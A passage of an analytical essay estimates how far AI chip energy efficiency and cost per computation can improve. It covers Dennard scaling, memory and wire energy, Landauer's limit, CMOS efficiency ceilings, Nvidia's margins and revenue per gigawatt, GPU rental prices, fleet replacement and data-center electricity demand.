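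Suppose engineers make a transistor 1.4 times smaller in every dimension, so that twice as many fit in the same area. Its capacitance falls 1.4 times. If they also lower the voltage 1.4 times, the square of the voltage halves, and each switch takes about 2.8 times less energy. Smaller transistors can also switch 1.4 times as often, so the power per unit of area changes by a factor of

2 × 1.4 ÷ 2.8 = 1.

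A chip of the same size and power could therefore do 2.8 times as many switches per second with each shrink.

This ended around 2004, according to *Architectures for the AI Era*, Jouppi's 2025 talk on Google's TPUs. Voltage stopped falling because a transistor never switches off completely. At room temperature, lowering its control voltage by 60 millivolts cuts the current tenfold at best, so at a very low supply voltage the on and off currents differ little. Either the idle transistors leak too much or the active ones become too slow. With the voltage fixed, the same shrink cuts the energy per switch by a factor of only 1.4. Twice as many transistors at the same clock speed then produce 1.4 times as much heat in the same area.

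Voltage could still fall somewhat from today's 0.7 volts or so. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews estimates of how far it could fall in CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all present processors. One study found that a multiplier circuit used the least energy at about 0.2 volts, because at lower voltages it leaked current for longer during each calculation. Another argued that practical chips need at least 0.5 volts. Since energy depends on the square of the voltage, a drop to 0.2 volts would cut energy use by a factor of about 12, and a drop to 0.5 volts by a factor of about 2. But circuits run more slowly at low voltage, so a buyer would need more of them to do the same work in the same time. That would raise hardware costs, and Huang's claim requires both cost and energy use to fall.

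The end of Dennard scaling slowed the trend known as Koomey's law, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey's observation that computations per joule double at a steady pace. According to *Sustainable Computing* (2022), Koomey first estimated a doubling every 1.57 years from the 1950s to 2010, then revised the pace since 2000 to every 2.6 years. Annual growth in computations per joule therefore fell from a factor of 1.56 to 1.31. Ho and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 2.7 years both for computers in general since 2000 and for GPUs doing 32-bit arithmetic.

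The best supercomputer efficiency on record has grown at a similar rate, about 1.3 times a year. It rose from 4.5 billion operations per second per watt in late 2013 to 65 billion in 2023, according to *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025).

Even before 2000, general-purpose computing never sustained a yearly doubling of efficiency. AI chips came closer, improving 1.8 times a year in Dally's data, largely by using numbers with fewer bits.

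### Where the energy goes

Fetching a number takes more energy than multiplying it, as Dally's figures show, partly because of the distance it travels. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) explains that the energy to send a bit along a wire is half the capacitance times the voltage squared, and that capacitance grows with length. Shrinking transistors does little to help, because wire capacitance stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimeter in industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022, according to Ho and colleagues. At 0.7 volts, sending a bit one millimeter takes about 0.05 picojoules. Moving a 16-bit number two thirds of a millimeter therefore takes as much energy as an operation on it, and an H100 is nearly 30 millimeters across.

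| Step, for one 16-bit number | Energy |
|---|---|
| One operation in an H100's matrix circuits | 0.5 picojoules |
| Moving the number across a chip | about 10 picojoules |
| Moving it from one chip to another | 16 to 160 picojoules |
| Reading it from high-bandwidth memory | 55 to 190 picojoules |

The arithmetic figure comes from *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026), and the two figures for moving data between or across chips come from the energy table of Ho and colleagues. The range for memory is wide, probably because the sources count different things. *RPU* (2026), a proposal for an inference chip, cites 3.4 picojoules per bit for HBM3e, the memory in the H200. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* uses 11.7 picojoules per bit for the H100.

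A direct measurement falls between them. In *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory*, Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested three H200 GPUs with a program that did little except read memory. The memory drew 248 watts per GPU on average, about 35% of the GPU's power budget, while delivering 4.52 terabytes per second. Dividing the power by the data rate gives 6.9 picojoules per bit, or 110 picojoules per 16-bit number.

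Given that figure, more efficient arithmetic alone can save only a limited share of the energy. During decode, a GPU uses each 16-bit weight it fetches for two operations per user in the batch. With one user, memory takes 55 picojoules per operation and arithmetic takes 0.5, so eliminating the arithmetic energy would save only 1%. With 100 users, memory and arithmetic each take about half a picojoule per operation. Making arithmetic ten times more efficient would then reduce total energy by a factor of only 1.8, and eliminating its energy use would reduce the total by a factor of less than 2. These estimates leave out the energy used to read users' caches, which would make the gains smaller.

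Power measurements on real systems are consistent with this. Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *The xPU-athalon* that Nvidia's A100 and H100 still drew 50% to 60% of their rated power while generating tokens, even though the arithmetic circuits spend much of that time waiting for data.

Chip designers have long reduced the problem by reusing each number after fetching it. Google's first TPU passed data directly between neighboring circuits in a 256-by-256 grid, which let it use each fetched number more than 100 times, according to Jouppi. But the task limits how many times a chip can reuse data.

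HBM4, the type of memory in Rubin, may use only slightly less energy per bit than HBM3e. Olgun and colleagues modeled it and estimated a saving of between 0% and 6% at full speed. They had no HBM4 chips to measure, so improvements in manufacturing could make the real saving larger. If their estimate is right, Rubin's memory uses about 1,000 watts at its full bandwidth of 19 terabytes per second, compared with 248 watts for the H200's memory, and most of the added bandwidth comes from using more power.

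The memory design proposed in *RPU* would use 1.45 picojoules per bit, 2.4 times less than the paper's figure for HBM3e, partly because data travels a shorter distance inside smaller memory dies. It would cost 1.8 times as much per gigabyte but provide five times the bandwidth per dollar. These are modeled estimates, and very large AI models would need many such memories. Still, the improvement would be a substantial part of the missing factor of 25. The design would lower both cost and energy for work that needs bandwidth more than capacity.

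### Landauer's principle

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit of information must release at least

E = k × T × ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, or 27°C, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Ordinary logic erases bits constantly. For example, an AND gate that outputs 0 has lost the information about which of its inputs were 0.

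Today's transistors use far more energy than this minimum. In *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026) calculate that switching a leading transistor once takes 30 to 50 attojoules (an attojoule is a millionth of a picojoule). That is 10,000 to 17,000 times Landauer's minimum.

Most of this gap can't be closed with ordinary digital logic. If each switch used only Landauer's minimum energy, random heat motion would constantly flip bits. The transistors in an H100 switch roughly 10 billion billion times a second, assuming a tenth of them switch in each clock cycle, so even one error per billion billion switches would mean about ten errors a second. Mamaluy and colleagues put the practical floor for reliable logic at about 100 × k × T, or 0.4 attojoules per switch, so the energy used by a single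 switch could fall about a hundredfold. A digital multiplication and addition also requires thousands of switches, each with wires to charge.

A calculation that ignores these obstacles gives a much higher limit. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes that an 8-bit operation erases only about ten bits, which would allow 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, about three million times its figure for current chips. On this estimate, thermodynamics alone doesn't rule out Huang's hope, even at the upper rate, though the calculation doesn't show that anyone could build such a chip.

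### An estimate for digital chips

Ho and colleagues tried to estimate how efficient a practical CMOS chip could become. Their model adds the energy of switching transistors to that of charging wires:

energy per operation = (switches × energy per switch) + (wires × capacitance per length × length × voltage²)

They considered 4-bit operations and gave each quantity a range of plausible values for a chip at the limit.

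| Quantity | Range | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 0.03 to 1 attojoule | Landauer's minimum plus a margin for reliability |
| Switches, and wires, per operation | 30 to 3,000 | A minimal multiplier has about 300 transistors, with a tenth switching at once; real chips add control circuits |
| Wire length per switch | 12.5 to 190 nanometers | About five times the spacing of future transistors |
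| Wire capacitance | 0.2 to 2 picofarads per centimeter | Today's value at the top, a tenfold improvement at the bottom |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | Theoretical studies and an industry roadmap |

At the middle of these ranges, transistors and wires use about the same energy. Ho and colleagues drew many random combinations of values from them and got a central estimate of 4.7 quadrillion 4-bit operations per joule. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction.

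To compare the 4-bit limit with the H100's 16-bit efficiency, Ho and colleagues assumed that the energy used per operation grows with the square of the number of bits. A 16-bit operation then takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, which puts the limit at 290 trillion 16-bit operations per joule. The H100 does 1.4 trillion, so the limit is about 207 times higher. In a summary of the paper, they put the possible improvement at 50 to 1,000 times.

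This estimate is probably optimistic for complete systems, because the model counts only the short wires inside the arithmetic unit. It leaves out moving data to and from memory and other chips, which already uses much of the energy. The estimate also depends heavily on how many switches an operation needs. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 has at least ten times as many transistors per operation as a bare multiplier, and they don't know how much of that overhead a useful chip could eliminate.

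Later work doesn't support a figure much larger than 207. Mamaluy and colleagues find room for a hundredfold improvement in a single switch, which is close to 207 although it comes from a separate calculation of the transistor's energy. Some estimates of the possible gain are much lower. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) puts the floor for CMOS at around 0.1 picojoules per operation, which would leave the H100 only a sevenfold gain. But that floor can't apply to numbers as short as 4 bits, because on Nvidia's own layout a Rubin site uses about 0.07 picojoules per dense 4-bit operation, even with cooling and networking included.

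### How soon chips would reach the limit

If the limit is H times today's efficiency and efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, chips reach it after

ln H ÷ ln g years.

The remaining room for improvement depends on which chip counts as today's best. In October 2024, Epoch AI listed Meta's MTIA as the most efficient, at up to 2.1 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, which leaves room for a 140-fold improvement. Rubin's published figures don't separate the GPU's power from the rest of the site's. If the GPU draws half of its 2.5-kilowatt share of the site's power, it does 3.2 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, which leaves a factor of 90. Counting 4-bit operations and the full 2.5 kilowatts leaves a factor of about 340. The 4-bit factor is higher partly because Rubin gains less than ninefold from using 4 bits instead of 16, while the model allows a 16-fold gain.

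| Remaining improvement | Basis | At 1.4 times a year | At 2 times a year | At 3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 times | H100, one standard deviation below | 11.0 years | 5.3 years | 3.4 years |
| 90 times | Rubin, 16-bit, half of site power | 13.4 years | 6.5 years | 4.1 years |
| 140 times | MTIA, 16-bit | 14.7 years | 7.1 years | 4.5 years |
| 200 times | H100, central estimate | 15.7 years | 7.6 years | 4.8 years |
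| 340 times | Rubin, 4-bit, all site power | 17.3 years | 8.4 years | 5.3 years |
| 1,000 times | H100, one standard deviation above | 20.5 years | 10.0 years | 6.3 years |

The H100 rows start in 2022, when Nvidia released the chip, and the Rubin rows start at the end of 2026. If efficiency doubles every year, a fivefold error in H moves the date by only 2.3 years.

Eight years of Huang's decade remain. Doubling every year until the end of 2034 would require a further 256-fold improvement, and tripling would require a 6,561-fold one. The chance that the remaining doublings are physically possible in CMOS is about one in three, taking 140-fold as the central estimate of the improvement left and using the uncertainty that Ho and colleagues give. With the two Rubin estimates, the chance ranges from a quarter to a little over a half. For tripling, it is 1% to 3%. These probabilities cover only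 what is physically possible, and engineers would still have to achieve nearly all of that improvement in eight years.

If energy efficiency keeps improving at its historical rate of 1.3 to 1.4 times a year, the limit probably won't matter before 2034. A US Department of Energy roadmap, cited by Mamaluy and colleagues, also aims for less than a doubling each year. Its target is a 100-fold improvement in the energy efficiency of microelectronics over a decade, or 1.58 times a year.

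The energy limit also limits how far the cost of compute can fall. Ho and colleagues note that an H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years at full power. If the hardware became free and its efficiency rose 207 times, the electricity for the same computation would still cost about $15. Compute per dollar could therefore rise at most about 2,300-fold from the H100's level unless electricity became cheaper. That would allow compute per dollar to double every year for ten years, but not to triple every year for that long.

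Total compute could still grow after chips reach this limit, but that would take more power plants. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year-long training run on such chips, using as much energy as the whole world did in 2021, could do about 10 billion times the computation that went into GPT-4.

### Ways around the limit

The estimate applies to digital CMOS chips that dissipate the energy of every switching event and keep memory separate from logic. Other technologies differ in one or more of these respects.

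*Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) describes reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, as the only way around Landauer's minimum. It requires logic whose inputs can be worked out from its outputs, and circuits that recover the energy stored in their wires. Taking ten times as long to charge the wires cuts the energy loss to roughly a tenth, but a chip then needs ten times as many circuits to do the same work per second, which raises the hardware cost. Ho and colleagues consider such designs very challenging to build in digital CMOS, and no major AI chip uses them.

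Superconducting circuits carry current without resistance and can switch with far less energy than transistors, but common designs work at around 4 kelvin. Removing one joule of heat at that temperature takes at least 74 joules of work, and real refrigerators need several times more. Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit is 75 times lower at 4 kelvin than at 300, but the work of even an ideal refrigerator cancels that gain exactly. Superconducting logic could still use less energy overall than today's transistors, which operate far above the minimum. However, it would need dense memory that works at these temperatures, and it has so far stayed mostly in research laboratories.

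Analog computing has produced working chips. In one design, memory cells store weights as electrical conductances. The current through each cell equals the voltage across it times its conductance, and the currents add up on a shared wire. The multiplications happen in the memory, so the weights don't have to be moved. According to Katti and colleagues, IBM's research chip HERMES does up to 9.8 trillion operations per second per watt this way, or 2.5 trillion in its more precise mode. Rubin does about 7 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt of site power, so HERMES has no clear advantage over a product already on sale, although IBM made HERMES with an older 14-nanometer process.

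Analog circuits have more room to improve than this comparison suggests. Mamaluy and colleagues argue that analog circuits could replace thousands of switches with a few transfers of charge, using 0.001 to 0.1 picojoules per operation in total. Neural networks also tolerate small errors, so their circuits could work below the minimum energy needed for reliable logic. But analog cells vary and drift, and converting between analog and digital signals uses energy. Katti and colleagues think racks of analog chips are unlikely to work alongside Nvidia's GPUs in data centers in the near term, and expect the chips to be used first in robots and sensors.

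Sending a bit through an optical fiber takes energy mainly at the two ends, so distance matters much less than in a wire. Google already connects racks of TPUs with optical switches. Computing with light is much less mature. Optical devices can multiply signals, but light is hard to store, and the system usually has to convert the results back into electrical signals. Optics is therefore likely to make links more efficient this decade without changing the energy used for arithmetic or memory.

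To make premise 2 true, one of these technologies would have to reach mass production by 2034 and match GPUs on price as well as energy.

### Fewer operations for each result

Physics limits operations per joule, but Huang's measure can also rise if each useful result needs fewer operations:

tokens per joule = operations per joule ÷ operations per token

If operations per joule keep growing 1.4 times a year, developers need to cut operations per token by 30% a year to double tokens per joule every year. That adds up to a 35-fold cut over a decade. Tripling tokens per joule every year requires a 53% annual cut, or about 2,000-fold over a decade.

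No known law of physics sets a minimum number of operations for a good answer. Forethought estimates that better software could make training about 12 orders of magnitude more efficient. The estimate starts from a rough comparison with the computation a human brain does in a lifetime of learning, then adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for better data and algorithms. It is very uncertain and concerns training, so it is weak evidence of how fast the operations per token could fall. Dally's forecast of a 10- to 100-fold gain from more efficient models is more relevant. If that gain came within the decade, it could provide the 35-fold reduction, but not the 2,000-fold one.

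## Chip prices, spending and electricity use when computing gets cheaper

Premise 3 is that buyers get the gains from better hardware as lower cost and lower energy use. So far they have received more of the energy saving than the cost saving, and the price of renting an AI chip rose sharply during 2026.

### How a gain divides between seller and buyer

When a new machine does more work but also costs more per hour, part of the gain goes to whoever receives the higher price. A Rubin GPU produces about 2.9 times as many tokens as a GB200 at ordinary speeds, but Ibarra and colleagues put its total cost of ownership (hardware, electricity, the building and running costs) at $3.57 an hour, 1.9 times the GB200's $1.84. On a logarithmic scale, the higher cost offset about three fifths of the gain, leaving the owner with two fifths.

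Most of the extra money goes to Nvidia. Nvidia reports that its gross margin, the share of revenue left after manufacturing costs, was 74.8% in the quarter that ended in October 2026, up from 73.4% a year earlier. The margin has stayed near 75% as systems became more expensive, so manufacturing costs must have risen roughly in step with prices. Of each extra $4 that customers pay, about $3 is gross profit for Nvidia and $1 goes to its suppliers.

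With such a high margin, prices could fall without any progress in engineering. If competition cut Nvidia's margin from 75% to 50%, the same chips would cost half as much. But this could happen only once, and spread over ten years it would add about 7% a year to the growth of performance per dollar.

Nvidia already faces some competition. *AI data center energy in 2026* (Mytton, 2026) quotes Amazon's claim that its Trainium2 chip has about 30% better price performance than comparable GPUs. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the TPUs Broadcom supplied to Google doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Competition has not yet lowered Nvidia's margin, probably because demand exceeds what all the suppliers together can make. In November an analyst asked whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to protect its market share. Colette Kress, the chief financial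 officer and interim chief executive (Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026)), avoided the question, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

### More dollars per gigawatt

Nvidia now reports how much it can earn from each gigawatt of data center capacity. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (August 2026), Kress and Huang put this at $18 billion for Hopper, $25 billion for Grace Blackwell and $40 billion for Vera Rubin. Nvidia's site layout fits about 400,000 Rubin GPUs into a gigawatt, so $40 billion is about $100,000 for each GPU and the equipment that goes with it.

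Part of this increase comes from Nvidia selling more of what goes into a data center, including central processors, several kinds of networking and the Groq chips for fast token generation. But the data center as a whole has also become more expensive. Huang put the total cost of a gigawatt at about $30 billion five years ago and $60 billion in August. In October he gave a lower figure of $50 billion, including land, power and the building, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote*.

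Spending per watt connects the two ratios in Huang's claim:

performance per dollar = performance per watt ÷ dollars per watt

If dollars per watt rise, the cost of computing falls more slowly than its energy use. The table shows the effect for a buyer moving from Grace Blackwell to Rubin, assuming Rubin produces twice as many tokens per megawatt as GB300, as it does at ordinary speeds.

| | Grace Blackwell | Rubin with the same power | Rubin with the same money |
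|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 1 gigawatt | 1 gigawatt | 0.63 gigawatts |
| Spending on Nvidia equipment | $25 billion | $40 billion | $25 billion |
| Work done | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |

Filling the same site costs another $15 billion. With a fixed budget, a buyer can fill less than two thirds of the site and gets only a quarter more work. Money is therefore a tighter limit than electricity when both are held constant, as Huang's claim requires.

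Over the four years from Hopper to Rubin, performance per watt of site power rose 5.3 times in 8-bit operations and 2.4 times in 16-bit operations, while Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt rose 2.2 times. Each dollar paid to Nvidia therefore bought 2.4 times as many 8-bit operations, a gain of 1.24 times a year, but hardly any more 16-bit operations. This slightly understates the improvement, because some of the extra revenue replaces equipment that customers used to buy from other companies. The cost of the whole site doubled, so the 8-bit gain per dollar of site cost was 1.28 times a year. Comparing Rubin's 4-bit operations with Hopper's 8-bit ones would raise that to about 1.5 times a year.

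Huang doesn't expect dollars per gigawatt to stop rising. When an analyst asked whether $40 billion would become $60 billion or $80 billion, Huang answered that "the perfect answer is actually infinity per gigawatt" and that fitting $1 trillion of computing into one gigawatt would be "a fantastic outcome". Spending more per gigawatt makes sense for a customer who has a fixed amount of power and can sell everything the site produces, but it is hard to reconcile with the podcast claim. Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt rose by a factor of 1.6 in the two years between GB200 and Rubin, or 1.26 a year. If that continued, performance per watt would have to grow by a factor of 2.5 a year for performance per dollar to double each year.

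Customers accept the higher price because power connections are scarce and a better chip makes each one more valuable. Nvidia can therefore charge for part of the value of the energy saving and still leave operators better off. In SemiAnalysis's model, a gigawatt of Rubin earns 42% more profit than a gigawatt of GB300 in its best configuration, Asianet Newsable reports.

Nvidia vice president Ian Buck argued in a talk translated by Andy730 (*英伟达副总裁Ian Buck：从 Vera Rubin 平台看 Agentic AI 时代的算力演进*) that the best way to cut the cost of a token is to make each generation much faster, not to sell cheaper GPUs. If a rack's performance rises 10 to 30 times, as in Buck's example, doubling its price hardly matters. But typical gains are much smaller, and if output rises threefold, doubling the price cancels more than half of the gain.

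### Component and rental prices in a shortage

Suppliers have recently taken a larger share. Epoch AI found that advanced packaging (which joins processor dies and memory into one unit) and high-bandwidth memory limited AI chip production in 2025, while the supply of processor dies did not. TSMC doesn't publish what it charges for wafers, the silicon discs that dies are cut from, but on this evidence wafers were not the scarcest input.

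By August 2026 Kress was describing "extreme pricing conditions in memory". Prices had risen more than Nvidia expected, and Kress expected them to rise further in 2027. Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity grew from $119 billion in the spring to $279 billion in the summer and $390 billion in October, and Nvidia attributed the latest increase mainly to multi-year memory contracts, according to Tom's Hardware. Memory makers are expanding, but when Huang was asked in August to rank the constraints, he replied that the "entire supply chain is challenged".

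For now, Nvidia is bearing some of the increase. It is honoring the prices in existing orders, so it expects its margin to fall to between 71% and 72% in the quarter that ends in January 2027. A fall from 75% to 71.5% at unchanged prices means manufacturing costs rose by about 14%. Nvidia then plans to raise its prices and bring the margin back to between 72% and 73%. A price rise of less than 4% would be enough if costs stayed the same, but further increases in memory prices would require a larger one. Nvidia hasn't announced how much it will raise its prices.

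Companies that rent chips have fared much worse than those that own them. By the autumn of 2026, renting an H200 cost 160% more than in January and renting a B200 cost 120% more, according to Ornn Data figures published by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and summarized in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. H100 rental prices rose 35%, and even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year. A yearly doubling of performance per dollar would have halved what renters paid for the same compute, but renters of the H200 and B200 paid more than twice as much.

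The size of the increase depends on which prices one counts. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found in mid-October that the median advertised price for an H100 was $3.53 an hour, while an index of actual transactions was $2.74. The cloud company Nebius charged more than either, and Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* lists its new on-demand rates.

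| GPU | Price per hour before 1 October 2026 | Price per hour after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.85 | $4.50 | 17% |
| H200 | $4.50 | $5.40 | 20% |
| B200 | $7.15 | $8.50 | 19% |
| B300 | $7.85 | $9.50 | 21% |

On the same day at Nebius, a renter gets about 1.2 times as much peak 8-bit compute per dollar from a B200 as from an H100, which is one generation older. The B200 does about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second and costs 1.9 times as much to rent. Some jobs gain more because the B200 also supports 4-bit numbers.

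Cloud companies seem to keep a large share of the gain during a shortage. Nebius's price for a B300 is four times Ibarra and colleagues' estimate of what a GB300 costs its owner. The true markup is smaller, because the two products differ slightly and on-demand prices have to cover hours when nobody rents the chip. In October Huang said that a gigawatt site could earn $40 billion a year. With 400,000 Rubin GPUs, that would be about $11 per GPU-hour, roughly three times the estimated cost of ownership, though Huang had a reason to be optimistic because he wanted customers to build more sites. Investors were less sure about the profits, and the yield on bonds of CoreWeave, one of the largest chip rental companies, had approached 15% the week before.

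On this evidence, premise 3 holds only weakly for owners and failed for many renters in 2026. This may change, because rental prices respond quickly to shortages and could fall just as quickly if supply caught up. But Nvidia expects supply to remain a bottleneck until at least January 2028, which would be more than three years into Huang's decade.

People who use AI models without renting chips have seen a different price trend. Epoch AI notes that GPT-4o was four to six times cheaper at launch than GPT-4 had been, despite being a better model. Much of that decline came from smaller and more efficient models, so it doesn't show that hardware savings reached users. In the same analysis, Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them with a model of fixed size is growing 3.4 times a year. If that continued, Epoch AI expects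 the largest models to become more expensive to use and ordinary users to move to smaller ones, which would also be improving.

### Replacing the fleet

Chips already in a data center don't improve when better ones come out, so buyers have to keep buying new chips for their compute to grow. "Constant cost" therefore has to mean constant spending every year. If buyers stopped spending, their compute would stop growing and then shrink as chips failed.

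Suppose an operator spends the same amount on chips each year and keeps each one for five years, so that a fifth of the fleet is new at any time. If performance per dollar grows by a factor of g each year, the fleet's average performance per dollar, as a fraction of the newest chips', is

(1 + 1/g + 1/g² + 1/g³ + 1/g⁴) ÷ 5.

| Yearly growth in new chips | Fleet average compared with the newest chips | Share of compute from the oldest fifth |
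|---|---|---|
| 1.34 times | 61% | 10% |
| 1.49 times | 53% | 8% |
| 2 times | 39% | 3% |
| 3 times | 30% | 1% |

The fleet lags behind the newest chips but still grows at the same rate, because each year all five batches are better than the previous year's by the same factor. When the rate for new chips changes, the fleet's growth takes several years to match it. If new chips went from improving 1.49 times a year to doubling each year, the fleet's compute would grow 1.68 times in the first year, 1.84 in the second and 1.93 in the third, and would reach the new rate in the fifth.

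The world's actual fleet is newer than the one in this example because spending has been rising. If spending grows 1.7 times a year and performance per dollar 1.49 times, most of the chips are recent purchases, and the fleet's average performance per dollar is 72% of the newest chips'. If spending suddenly stopped rising, compute growth would fall gradually from 2.5 times a year towards 1.49. It would be 1.9 times in the first year, then 1.7, 1.6 and 1.5, because each year's purchases would replace an older batch that had cost much less. Growth in total compute would therefore overstate the constant-cost rate for a few years.

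Owners can also change how long they keep their chips. An H100 rents for $2.74 an hour and uses about 7 cents of electricity in that time, at the electricity price Ho and colleagues assume, so electricity costs alone give its owner little reason to replace it. Buck said in his talk that Google Cloud still rents out Nvidia's Volta chips, which date from 2017. Andreessen Horowitz found that rental prices in 2026 were 9% to 143% above what they would have been if chips lost their value evenly over six years.

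A shortage of power strengthens the case for replacing old chips, because they take up connections that new ones could use. The operator can keep the building when it replaces the chips. Nvidia said in August that a planned site in Portsmouth, Ohio, which will supply OpenAI with 4.25 gigawatts, could go through several generations of chips in 20 years. On Huang's figures, about $20 billion of the $60 billion cost of a gigawatt pays for things other than Nvidia's equipment. If all of that could be reused, each upgrade would cost about a third less than a new site, though new racks may need different cooling and power equipment.

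Replacing old chips with new ones also requires continued financing. In August, Kress said that the leading AI developers were growing faster than their balance sheets and credit could support. Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in them and was working with six financial companies to raise more than $500 billion from others. By October it had also taken on up to $118 billion of exposure through guarantees. A credit squeeze could therefore slow the arrival of new chips and the fleet's progress, even if Nvidia's engineers achieved everything Huang hoped for.

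### Why electricity use rises as chips become more efficient

Electricity use rises whenever the amount of computing grows faster than its efficiency. Efficiency can itself cause some of that growth, because people use more of a service when it gets cheaper. Economists call this the rebound effect, and it offsets some of the energy saved. If the extra use outweighs the saving, total energy use rises. This is called the Jevons effect, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines were increasing Britain's coal consumption.

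Whether energy use rises as computing becomes more efficient depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which measures how strongly use responds to price. If efficiency doubles and the price of the service halves, use is multiplied by 2 to the power ε and energy use by 2 to the power (ε − 1), so energy use rises if ε is greater than 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, use grows by a factor of 1.4 and energy use falls by 29%. With an elasticity of 1.5, use grows by a factor of 2.8 and energy use rises by 41%.

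This example assumes that the price falls by as much as energy use does. The price of AI computing would fall by much less, because electricity is a small part of the cost. On Ho and colleagues' figures, halving an H100's electricity use would lower its total cost over five years by only 4.5%. For total energy use to stay the same, that price cut would have to double the amount of computing used, which would take an elasticity of about 15. So energy savings alone can't produce a Jevons effect for AI, but falling hardware costs could, since hardware makes up most of the price.

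The recent growth in electricity use doesn't look like a pure rebound effect either. If people were using more compute only because it had become cheaper, the price would have fallen. In 2026 rental prices rose while the world's installed compute grew 2.6 times, so demand itself had increased. One reason is that AI agents do long tasks without waiting for a person. Huang estimated in August that an agent needs 15 to 100 times as much compute as a person using the same AI.

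Efficiency still contributes, but partly through suppliers. More efficient chips produce more from each gigawatt, which makes it more profitable to build additional capacity. An operator with unmet demand and a fixed power supply will also use all of its power however efficient its chips are, so replacing them with chips that are twice as efficient doubles the output without saving electricity.

Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts if they ran at full power, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. The estimate multiplies the chips' total rated power by 2.5 to allow for servers, networks, cooling and other equipment, and does not measure average use. AI still accounts for only a few percent of electricity consumption in the United States, less than lighting or air conditioning, but the power that data centers need has been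 roughly doubling every year (Epoch AI).

The multiplier of 2.5 matches a separate breakdown by Epoch AI, in which GPUs draw about 40% of a data center's power at peak. If only the GPUs improved, the site could do at most 1.67 times as much work per watt, because even GPUs that used no electricity would leave 60% of its consumption. For larger gains, the processors, memory, networks and power supplies in the servers have to improve too.

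Better cooling could make a Rubin site at most about 10% more efficient. Mytton points out that ordinary companies once saved a lot of energy by moving their computing from inefficient server rooms to modern cloud data centers, but that AI developers can't make this saving because they started in modern data centers. They depend instead on better chips, better models and fuller use of their machines.

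Even if efficiency doubled every year, demand could grow faster. Epoch AI's estimate of tenfold growth in tokens combines models of very different sizes, so compute may not have grown tenfold. But the record for power capacity at a single site has been doubling every ten months, so the companies building the largest sites don't expect efficiency gains to keep their power needs constant.

### Whether electricity limits AI in the United States

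Nvidia has a commercial reason to describe power as the main limit, because a power shortage makes efficient chips more valuable. It told investors in its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that more tokens per watt "translates to revenues as data centers are power limited". A year later, Huang said that customers often had to secure land, power and buildings two or three years ahead.

A December 2025 Epoch AI newsletter argued instead that power is less of a bottleneck in the United States than most people think. Data center economics support this view. At about 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the rate implied by Ho and colleagues' figures, the electricity to run a one-gigawatt site continuously for a year costs about $0.9 billion, while Huang estimates the site's revenue at $40 billion. Doubling the electricity price for a year would cost the operator about as much as opening the site eight days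 late. AI companies can therefore afford expensive sources of power, such as their own gas turbines or batteries, that most other industries would reject.

But AI companies can't always get power quickly, even if they can pay for it. Utilities need time to build grid connections, and suppliers of generating equipment have waiting lists. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that OpenAI's Stargate project had only 0.3 gigawatts operating, out of more than 9 gigawatts planned by 2029. That gap alone doesn't prove a power shortage, since a project also needs buildings, chips and financing. Both sides can accept that AI companies would pay for more power, so they disagree mostly about how long it takes to add it.

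Chip prices are some evidence that power was not the tightest limit in 2026. Rental prices for A100s and H100s rose. If sites had been full and new chips plentiful, operators would have replaced these old chips with ones that do several times as much with the same power, and the old chips would have lost most of their value. Nvidia was also selling everything it could make. Customers' forecasts implied that its sales would double in the following year, while Nvidia expected to have enough supply for growth of only about 70%, later raised to 75%. But some of those customers may have been ordering chips before they had power for them, and an old chip that already has a power connection is worth more while new sites are waiting for theirs. So power may well limit particular companies and regions, but the shortage of chips seems to have been the more general problem.

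Developers can also avoid local power limits by splitting a training run across sites. Epoch AI has described how a 10-gigawatt run could be spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. It expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts first, presumably because one large site is simpler to run.

Huang's claim depends partly on which limit is tighter, because that affects what buyers pay for. Buyers will pay more for performance per watt when power is scarce, and Nvidia can keep raising its revenue per gigawatt. If power is easy to get, chips have to compete on performance per dollar, and buyers are likely to keep more of the gain.

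### Constant-cost growth while budgets are rising

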